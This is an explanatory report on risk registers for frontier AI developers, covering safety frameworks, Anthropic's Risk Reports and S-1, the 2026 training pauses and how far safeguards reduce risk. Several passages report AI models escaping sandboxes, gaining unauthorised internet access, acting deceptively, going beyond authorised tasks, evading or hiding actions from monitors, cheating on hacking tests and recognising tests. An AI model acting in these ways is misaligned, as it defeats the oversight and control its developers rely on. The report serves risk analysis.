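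Developers publish almost nothing that would fill a register's owner field. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position, the Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer is responsible for the policy as a whole, whereas a register assigns each risk to someone.

The study grades published commitments, which may not match what a company does. A company with careful internal practices but a short framework would score badly. xAI, by contrast, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card (another name for a system card). The criteria also give credit for having a process, regardless of its quality, so a company could earn marks for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

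SaferAI is not a detached judge either. Campos and Papadatos co-wrote the study, so they helped to mark companies against a method they had proposed themselves. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of G42, which came third. The study discloses this contribution and gives reasons for all 780 scores. Other assessors rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead, mainly because Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments. The gaps that nearly all the frameworks share are probably more reliable findings than the ranking, and the one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little.

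All twelve scores are for frameworks that predate February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its own. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version SaferAI scored, commits the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards keep the risk "below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and states that the company cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. The rewrite also introduced the Risk Reports and the roadmap. A new assessment might therefore score Anthropic higher on analysis and lower on firm commitments.

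These revisions show why Ziosi and colleagues want a history of changes in each entry. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023 and keeps a public log with reasons. Stelling and colleagues point out that without such a log, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a sensible correction from a weaker commitment. They give the example of xAI, whose draft framework had specific capability thresholds that the company removed from the final version in August 2025. By then, xAI had already released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

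### Anthropic's Risk Reports and roadmap

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a register. Under the company's current policy, each report covers all of Anthropic's released models, as well as internal models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those in earlier reports. For each threat, Anthropic must describe how a model might cause the harm, the evidence about its abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards and their effectiveness. It must then assess the "leftover risk" (the residual risk), but it need not give a separate level for inherent risk. It must also explain whether the benefits justify the risk, and report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards changed or departed from the previous report.

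The second report came out on 14 August 2026 and has 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In its part on misalignment (models acting on aims that their developer did not intend), Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Its limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This is far more detail than a row in a register could hold. The report resembles the risk detail record in NIST's scheme, a longer file that accompanies the register, but the short register itself is missing.

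Even the number of entries in the August report is open to interpretation. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts three threat models: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, counts four. The counts probably differ because Anthropic's policy has separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons.

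According to ai.rud.is, two of the four risk levels rose between the reports, though neither went above "low". Misalignment went from "very low" to "low". The rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons also worsened, after Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what models answer). As in the fictional coding agent's entry, the residual level rose because a safeguard was found to be weak, and in this case it rose for past months too.

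Anthropic announced in February that its Risk Reports would "quantify risk" across its deployed models. But readers of the August report quote risk levels expressed in words, which are hard to add together or compare with a numerical tolerance. These levels also mix the estimate with the uncertainty about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic raised one level because it had become less certain, while stating that its arguments "likely still support" the previous "very low". If a register had given a range next to the best estimate, Anthropic could have widened the range without changing the estimate.

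Outsiders can at least challenge Anthropic's reasons for each level. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and concluded that it did not adequately support a rating of "very low". According to the blog, the level for automated research stayed at "low" in August, but METR's description suggests that it rose from "very low", which would make it the third level to rise.

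Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap provides the information that a risk register would put in its action-plan field. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives former goals with their target dates and statuses. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses) by 1 January 2027. It stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. It built an automated system, compared the results with bounties it ran between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

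A register's action plan should look much like this, with a completion test that the company chose in advance. But this example has no individual owner and no estimate of how much the new system lowers the risk. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets and "not hard commitments", but says it will avoid making them easier just because it has missed them.

Published dates also let outsiders notice a late review. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that hurried testing reveals less of what a model can do. The argument is reasonable, but the change also doubled how long a dangerous ability could go unnoticed.

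### Risk factors in the S-1

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must tell investors what could go wrong. The S-1 that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 has 93 pages of risks out of 335, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX's filing has 38 pages of risks out of more than 250, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press article published by Boston 25 News.

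Many of the risks in Anthropic's IPO filing could apply to any large technology company. Anthropic might lose key staff, fail to secure enough computing power, meet local opposition to data centres or lose one of the few customers that provide much of its revenue. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* also mentions copyright disputes and special taxes on AI. Other risks are specific to frontier AI. Models might resist being shut down, help people build weapons, or pass on flaws to the models they help create. The company also warns that insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

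Anthropic's S-1 filing states that advanced AI systems could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It acknowledges that people inside Anthropic share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But the Associated Press describes risk factors as "the things that could hurt potential shareholders' investments", and most of the quoted passages end with the effect on the company. For example, models developing too fast for adequate safeguards could "increase the likelihood of safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm" and so damage the business. In the hospital example, such a list would record harm to patients as lawsuits and cancelled contracts.

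Some passages describe harm to the public without tying it to harm to the company. Anthropic warns that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that "harm society", with no mention of its own revenue. But the newsletter thezvi complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and treats misalignment mostly as a prosaic problem, so that Anthropic sounds as much as possible like a normal company.

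The S-1 lists many risks but has little else that belongs in a register. It uses the same "could" for the loss of an important customer and the end of humanity, so an investor has to guess the probabilities. Its breadth is still useful, because the Responsible Scaling Policy covers only catastrophic risks, while the S-1 also covers shortages and disputes that might disrupt Anthropic's strategy. The S-1 also contains some candid remarks about safety. Nolan quotes a warning that models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure how well it has aligned them "may decline as a result". In a register, this warning would go next to the indicators, as a reason to trust them less.

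*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares went on sale on 19 November. Listed companies in the United States include risk factors in their annual reports, so investors can expect Anthropic to update its risk factors regularly.

### One entry from five documents

Automated AI research is a good test of how well these documents work together, because all five deal with it or with a safeguard against it. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that the company reaches if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also reaches it if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation a plausible cause of much of the increase. For example, if developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined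 gain is 9 times. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81 times.

The original S-1 did not mention that this threshold was close. In an amendment on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026). On 9 November, the company wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it believed this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic announced in a second amendment that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading.

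A reader who put the public information into one entry in mid-November would get something like this.

| Field | What is public | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | AI speeds up AI research so much that other dangers develop very quickly | Anthropic, policy |
| KRI threshold | Double the normal rate of progress, or models that could replace the research staff | Anthropic, policy |
| KRI now | Met, on expectations; not met by Mythos 5.2 | Zinner, on the S-1 and system card |
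| Tolerance | No number | Anthropic, policy |
| Residual level | "Low", for February to July | ai.rud.is, on the Risk Report |
| Owner | Nobody for this risk alone | Anthropic, policy |
| Treatment | Security research, logs of critical development work, alignment assessments, better red teaming | Anthropic, policy |
| Action plan | Red-teaming goal for chemical and biological classifiers complete | Anthropic, roadmap |
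| Next review | By mid-February 2027 | Six months after the August report |

The entry is fairly complete, but its parts have different dates. The residual level dates from before Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, and a risk owner with a register would reopen the entry on the day of that determination. The policy provides for extra analyses between Risk Reports in two cases, but both concern a particular model that the company has already put into use, publicly or internally. A determination about future models might not trigger either.

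Anthropic may choose to update the level sooner. On 5 November, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised to publish an analysis of how fast the company is progressing internally and where it stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He was responding to a METR study which found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding does not settle whether the company has met the threshold, because the policy's baseline is the rate of progress before AI contributed significantly to the research, not the previous year's rate.

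Ghosts in the Machine also reports that Anthropic admitted in the first amendment that it had failed to notice such an acceleration until after it had happened. If the company's indicator can lag behind the risk like this, scheduled reviews every three to six months seem too infrequent.

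## When does a developer avoid a risk by not training or not releasing a model?

When no safeguard brings a risk within tolerance, a developer can still avoid it, which strictly means giving up the activity for good, as the bakery would by dropping its nut-free range. If the bakery closes the range for six weeks while builders finish the separate room, it only delays the risk, and any lasting improvement comes from the room. If it sells nut-free cakes to two cafés instead of twenty, it reduces the risk because fewer people can eat from a bad batch.

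A developer can cancel a model, start training it later, or release it to a few customers first, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. How much a delay helps depends on what the developer does with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of that time. He thinks they could use an extra year or two now to make a serious failure much less likely.

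Whether a decision counts as avoidance also depends on how the register describes the activity. A company that cancels one model and later releases a similar one has avoided the risk of "releasing this model" but only delayed the risk of "releasing a model this capable". The second description is usually more accurate, because the harm comes from what the model can do. A company that trains a model but never releases it avoids misuse by customers, but someone could still steal the model, and it could still cause damage inside the company.

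### The pauses and cancellations of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. The two-week pause covered reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models that OpenAI was preparing to deploy. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic also said that month that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks its models train on, for several weeks.

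OpenAI's second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and sent teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. Some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October. It also barred internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors.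 OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to strict avoidance. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so because the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. The model also wrote better and handled complex jobs more independently, so OpenAI gave up a real improvement. But OpenAI hopes to build later models on the same base, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. By late November, OpenAI's published measurements included a GPT-6.2.

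On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company wanted to protect the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 internal security issues.

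Anthropic's delay is limited in scope. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models, but it updated its Mythos and Fable models as recently as 9 November. On 3 December, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) still gave January as the new start of pretraining. Amodei said he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

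| Case | What stopped | For how long | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models close to deployment | Two weeks; longer for the largest run | Delay |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Delay |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Delay, followed by reduction |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release of the model | No new date | Avoidance for this model, delay for the capability |
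| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Delay |

No company in these cases permanently gave up a level of capability. A register that listed every case under "avoid" would lead readers to think the risks had gone away.

### What Anthropic used to promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained a firmer commitment to avoidance, a promise not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that promise. If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

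Anthropic reasons that a careful developer who stops while others continue may leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose access to the strongest models for its safety research. Amodei makes a broader case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but this condition depends on the company's own beliefs, so no test score would oblige it to stop.

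Critics answer that a promise with such conditions may never apply. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, calls Anthropic's earlier pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same "a pledge that never has to be kept". The new delay does not depend on rivals, but the post objects that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied, and that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts.

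The November delay counts in Anthropic's favour because the company delayed without waiting for its rivals. It is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would behave if a pause had to last a year. A firm commitment is most valuable when keeping it is expensive, and Anthropic has withdrawn the one that would have covered such a pause.

### Does it help to stop alone?

The argument against one developer stopping on its own is that rivals will build the dangerous model anyway. The public would then face much the same risk, and the developer that stopped would have less influence over how the industry handles it.

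How much a pause achieves depends first on the developer's lead. If rivals keep working at the same speed, a pause delays the frontier by the length of the pause or the lead, whichever is shorter, so a pause by a developer with no lead causes no delay. If a developer three months ahead of its nearest rival pauses for six weeks, the next advance in capability arrives up to six weeks late. If it pauses for a year, the rival catches up after three months and keeps going, so the advance arrives three months late and the developer that paused ends the year nine months behind.

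Amodei says that leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. On those figures, a six-week pause by the leader could delay the frontier by the full six weeks, but most of a year-long pause would add no further delay because rivals would have caught up. The delay may be longer if rivals learn from the leader's models. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the whole field, so a leader that pauses could also slow its followers a little.

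A pause might also influence rivals. Amodei's "Race to the Top" theory is that recruits, customers and journalists reward a company for responsible practices until others copy them. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He says the strategy works best for the leading company but still works to some extent for others. A company that fell behind by pausing would therefore keep some of its influence, which weakens the case against pausing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the same point and adds that a company racing to stay ahead induces others to race.

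There is little evidence that one company's restraint changes another's behaviour. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a staff meeting about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. The article appeared on 11 September, a day before Amodei published his first essay. Three days later, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman publicly supported pacing and thought the shift towards safety would be worth its cost. The two men may simply have been reacting to the same incidents. On 30 November OpenAI published proposals for shared standards within hours of Amodei's second essay, but a matching delay would have been much better evidence of influence.

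A developer that stops alone can often still reduce the total risk, depending on where the risk arises. Suppose five developers each have an independent 0.8% chance per year that a model escapes during training and does serious damage. The chance of at least one such accident in a year is about 3.9%. If one developer stops training and the other four carry on, it falls to about 3.2%. But withholding a model may do little to prevent misuse if criminals can rent an equally capable one elsewhere.

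OpenAI's training pauses concerned accidents in its own systems, so they could reduce the risk to the public without help from rivals. Anthropic's attempt to make its weights harder to steal could do the same. It is harder for one developer to reduce the risk that AI research will advance faster than humans can oversee it, because the first company to reach that point could impose the consequences on everyone.

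### Stopping together

The usual response to such risks is that developers should slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if everyone held back. An agreement to slow down can change this only if each company can see that the others are keeping to it.

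Many employees want such an agreement. By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement by staff of frontier AI companies, according to akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the signatory list. Of these, 267 signed anonymously. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." According to Axios, the two main obstacles are the money already invested in AI and the fear that a slowdown by American companies would let China take the lead.

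Amodei's September essay took up the idea of pacing, by which he means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, not a halt to training. He proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee, so that others can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic committed to this step alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some forms of agreement raise legal difficulties and would need government support.
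- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In November Amodei asked for legislation because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Under his proposal, regulators could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Developers would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations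 of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a critical level of capability, so the waits would total 84 days.

Companies also need to agree on what triggers a pause. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause, other developers would pause related work, and all would resume only once adequate precautions were in place. An indicator in one company's risk register would then be a reason for every company to act.

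OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, so that cautious companies do not lose out. It suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of eight means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI has published its own perplexity figures even though they help competitors. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes this but objects that perplexity covers only pretraining and that scores are hard to compare between companies because their data and methods differ.

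By the earlier reasoning, even if all American companies paused together, they could delay the frontier by only about six to 12 months before Chinese developers caught up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If the talks fail, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build these systems safely, which nobody has measured.

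### What the register should record

Avoiding or delaying one risk can create others. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI says that its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. In its October S-1, Anthropic disclosed its delay to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Delay may also harm the public, because customers who cannot get the cautious company's model may use one with weaker safeguards, and patients may wait longer for treatments that AI could help discover.

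A delay can also change the risk it postpones. If Anthropic finds better training methods through smaller experiments before January, the model it then trains could be more capable than the one it planned for November. A company that resumes training behind schedule may also be tempted to shorten its tests. The risk owner should therefore reassess the inherent risk before training begins.

A register entry for the delay should state which activity has stopped and what continues, and link to entries for the risks the delay creates, each with its own owner. It should also name the person who can authorise a restart and the tests required before then. OpenAI's attack on its own research environments is a useful example because it gave the company evidence about whether agents could still escape. For Anthropic's January run, an equivalent test might require outside testers to try to steal the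 weights a set number of times and fail. Evaluators working inside the company could then check the result and the date training began.

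## How does a developer reduce a risk, and how much remains?

A developer that goes ahead with a model needs safeguards to reduce the risks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) groups its members' safeguards into five types: limiting what a model knows, training it to behave well, detecting and blocking harmful use, controlling access, and helping outsiders defend themselves. For a risk register, it is more useful to sort safeguards by whether they mainly lower the likelihood of harm or limit its consequences.

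| Safeguard | Mainly lowers | What it does | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Likelihood | Keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model | Knowledge that users supply later |
| Refusal training | Likelihood | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | The underlying ability, which a jailbreak can bring out |
| Classifiers | Likelihood | Block harmful exchanges that the model does not refuse | Harm they do not recognise |
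| Customer checks | Likelihood | Keep the strongest functions from unverified users | Misuse by a verified customer, or by someone who takes over the account |
| Security of model weights | Likelihood | Makes theft harder | Misuse through ordinary access |
| Staged release | Consequences | Exposes fewer people before the developer finds a fault | Faults that appear only in wide use |
| Monitoring | Consequences | Cuts harmful activity short | Damage done before anyone intervenes |
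| Rapid withdrawal | Consequences | Stops further use | Anything users have already obtained |
| Help for defenders | Consequences | Lets software makers fix flaws sooner | Systems whose owners do not install the fixes |

Filtering dangerous material out of training data seems to be the most thorough way to limit what a model knows, because the model never trains on that material. However, the Frontier Model Forum points out that the same biological data can help with both vaccines and pathogens, so removing all of it would make a model much less useful. A model may also infer dangerous knowledge from harmless material. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, may be reversible with a little further training. Because of these limits, developers in mid-2025 relied more on safeguards that operate once a model is in use.

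A measure that limits consequences can also lower the likelihood recorded in a risk register if the entry defines the event by a minimum level of harm. The fictional coding agent's entry covers attacks that cost more than $500 million. If faster detection cuts the cost of a typical attack from $600 million to $300 million, such attacks still happen but no longer count toward the entry, so its residual risk level falls. The risk owner needs another entry for the smaller attacks, or the register will omit them.

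### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A Critical model must also have adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-day flaws (those the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

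OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI tightened its internal controls and paused any work that did not comply, more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. It was sensible to act before being certain, because tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

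OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because Astra had seen some old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI then built a test from more recent flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two zero-days.

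OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on real software without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, it produced a working attack on a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI based its decision on the more worrying results, which is the right choice for a developer that wants an upper bound.

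The Critical level requires safeguards against misuse and against harmful actions that the model takes on its own. Inside the company, OpenAI encrypted Astra's weights, monitored every task in which the model used tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. For customers, it combined refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and restricted access. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), only a small group of testers would have the most advanced cyber functions at first, and defenders in the Daybreak Blue access programme would get them next.

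In tests, the restriction reduces the share of tasks Astra completes when asked to write a demonstration attack from 92% with Daybreak Blue to 2.4% without it. The model still has the ability, so much of the remaining risk depends on who holds a trusted account. OpenAI includes the takeover of such accounts among its threats.

The safeguards also affect legitimate customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. In biology, where Astra is at the High level, it handles 0.2% of severe requests unsafely, down from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrongly refuses 2.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.1%. That seems a good trade-off, but a register should record both changes.

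OpenAI says its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" but gives no percentage for the residual risk. It says its monitor for unauthorised actions may miss some or intervene too late. For certain requests, the monitor can only raise an alert, because they have no lasting identifier that would let it pause the conversation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

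The meaning of "sufficiently" could also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was therefore revising its standard at about the time it judged Astra against it.

### Claude Opus 5.5 between two thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns help making novel weapons, which takes rare expertise. Anthropic (2026) summarises its decision on Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, in its Transparency Hub.

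Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities because the model is broadly as capable as earlier ones that it had cautiously placed at that level. CB-1 requires matching safeguards, including real-time classifiers.

The decision on CB-2 was closer. Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had judged below the threshold. Experts who probed Opus 5.5 found the same weaknesses. It struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research after relying on abstracts, and made scientific errors that users without expertise did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace scarce human experts.

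The last weakness is less reassuring if the user is an expert. In June, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, it called its CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for previous models and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Opus 5.5 is probably at least as capable, since Mythos 5.1 was a modest improvement on Mythos 5. A model below CB-2 can therefore still make a group that already has good scientists more dangerous.

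If safeguards depend only on thresholds, a model just below a threshold gets the same protection as one far below it. Anthropic appears to have avoided this problem by tightening safeguards between thresholds. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 are both at CB-1, but Sonnet 5.5 is much weaker at the work relevant to novel weapons. It has only the narrower classifiers, while Opus 5.5 has expanded safeguards that also restrict biology research with both beneficial and harmful uses.

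Anthropic has published less evidence for the safeguards than for the threshold decision. Its summary for Opus 5.5 doesn't include a failure rate for the classifiers or a residual risk level for chemical and biological weapons. For Mythos 5.1, which has similar abilities, Anthropic called the remaining catastrophic risk in this category "low but not negligible".

### What would justify a claimed reduction

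A developer can start by measuring how often a safeguard fails. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got past refusal training therefore fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. This reduction applies only to the attacks tested. The older model was also at a disadvantage if OpenAI chose prompts designed to beat earlier models, as it did in the system card's jailbreak tests.

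Tests should include attacks that adapt, because real attackers do. OpenAI also ran attacks in which the attacking program could adjust its approach based on Astra's answers. Astra passed only if it gave no harmful help in any of a fixed number of attempts. This is closer to the attack campaigns counted in the fictional entry than a test of a single refusal would be.

OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by breaking into the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. How much a result with no failures proves depends on the number of tests. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, so 100 tests without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and showing that the rate is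 below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

Even 3,000 tests without a failure would be weak evidence of how the model behaves outside testing if it behaved differently when it recognised a test. On 9 September, six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Safeguards can also distort capability measurements. On one set of questions about practical laboratory work, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's warning level of 80%. Many of the wrong answers were refusals, and the score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct. A developer that used the raw score as its KRI would count the benefit of refusal training twice, once as lower inherent risk and again as a better KCI.

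A safeguard also works only where it is switched on. If a classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests it checks but covers only 90% of traffic, it blocks at most 85.5% of all harmful requests, and fewer if attackers move to uncovered traffic. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its classifiers was a failure of this kind, and no test of the classifiers' accuracy would have revealed it.

Outsiders can help with all of this because they have less reason than the developer to stop looking for problems. Their tests need to cover the safeguards as well as the model. Irregular's results, for example, are good evidence of what Astra can do, but they do not show how often an attacker would get past its safeguards. METR and Redwood Research provided evidence about safeguards when they found a way for agents to hide actions from OpenAI's monitors.

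### Why the failure rates do not simply multiply

Suppose refusal training and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that 1% of attacks get through both. This is correct only if the classifier is just as good at stopping the attacks that refusal training missed as it is at stopping attacks in general. The share that gets through is

(share the first safeguard misses) × (share of those that the second also misses).

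Suppose refusal training and a classifier each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both (10% × 10%). If the classifier misses 40% of the attacks that beat refusal training, 4% get past both. If the same weakness defeats both, 10% get through and the classifier has added nothing. Adding a third safeguard with that weakness and the same miss rate would appear to reduce the share to 0.1% if independence were assumed, but it would remain 10%.

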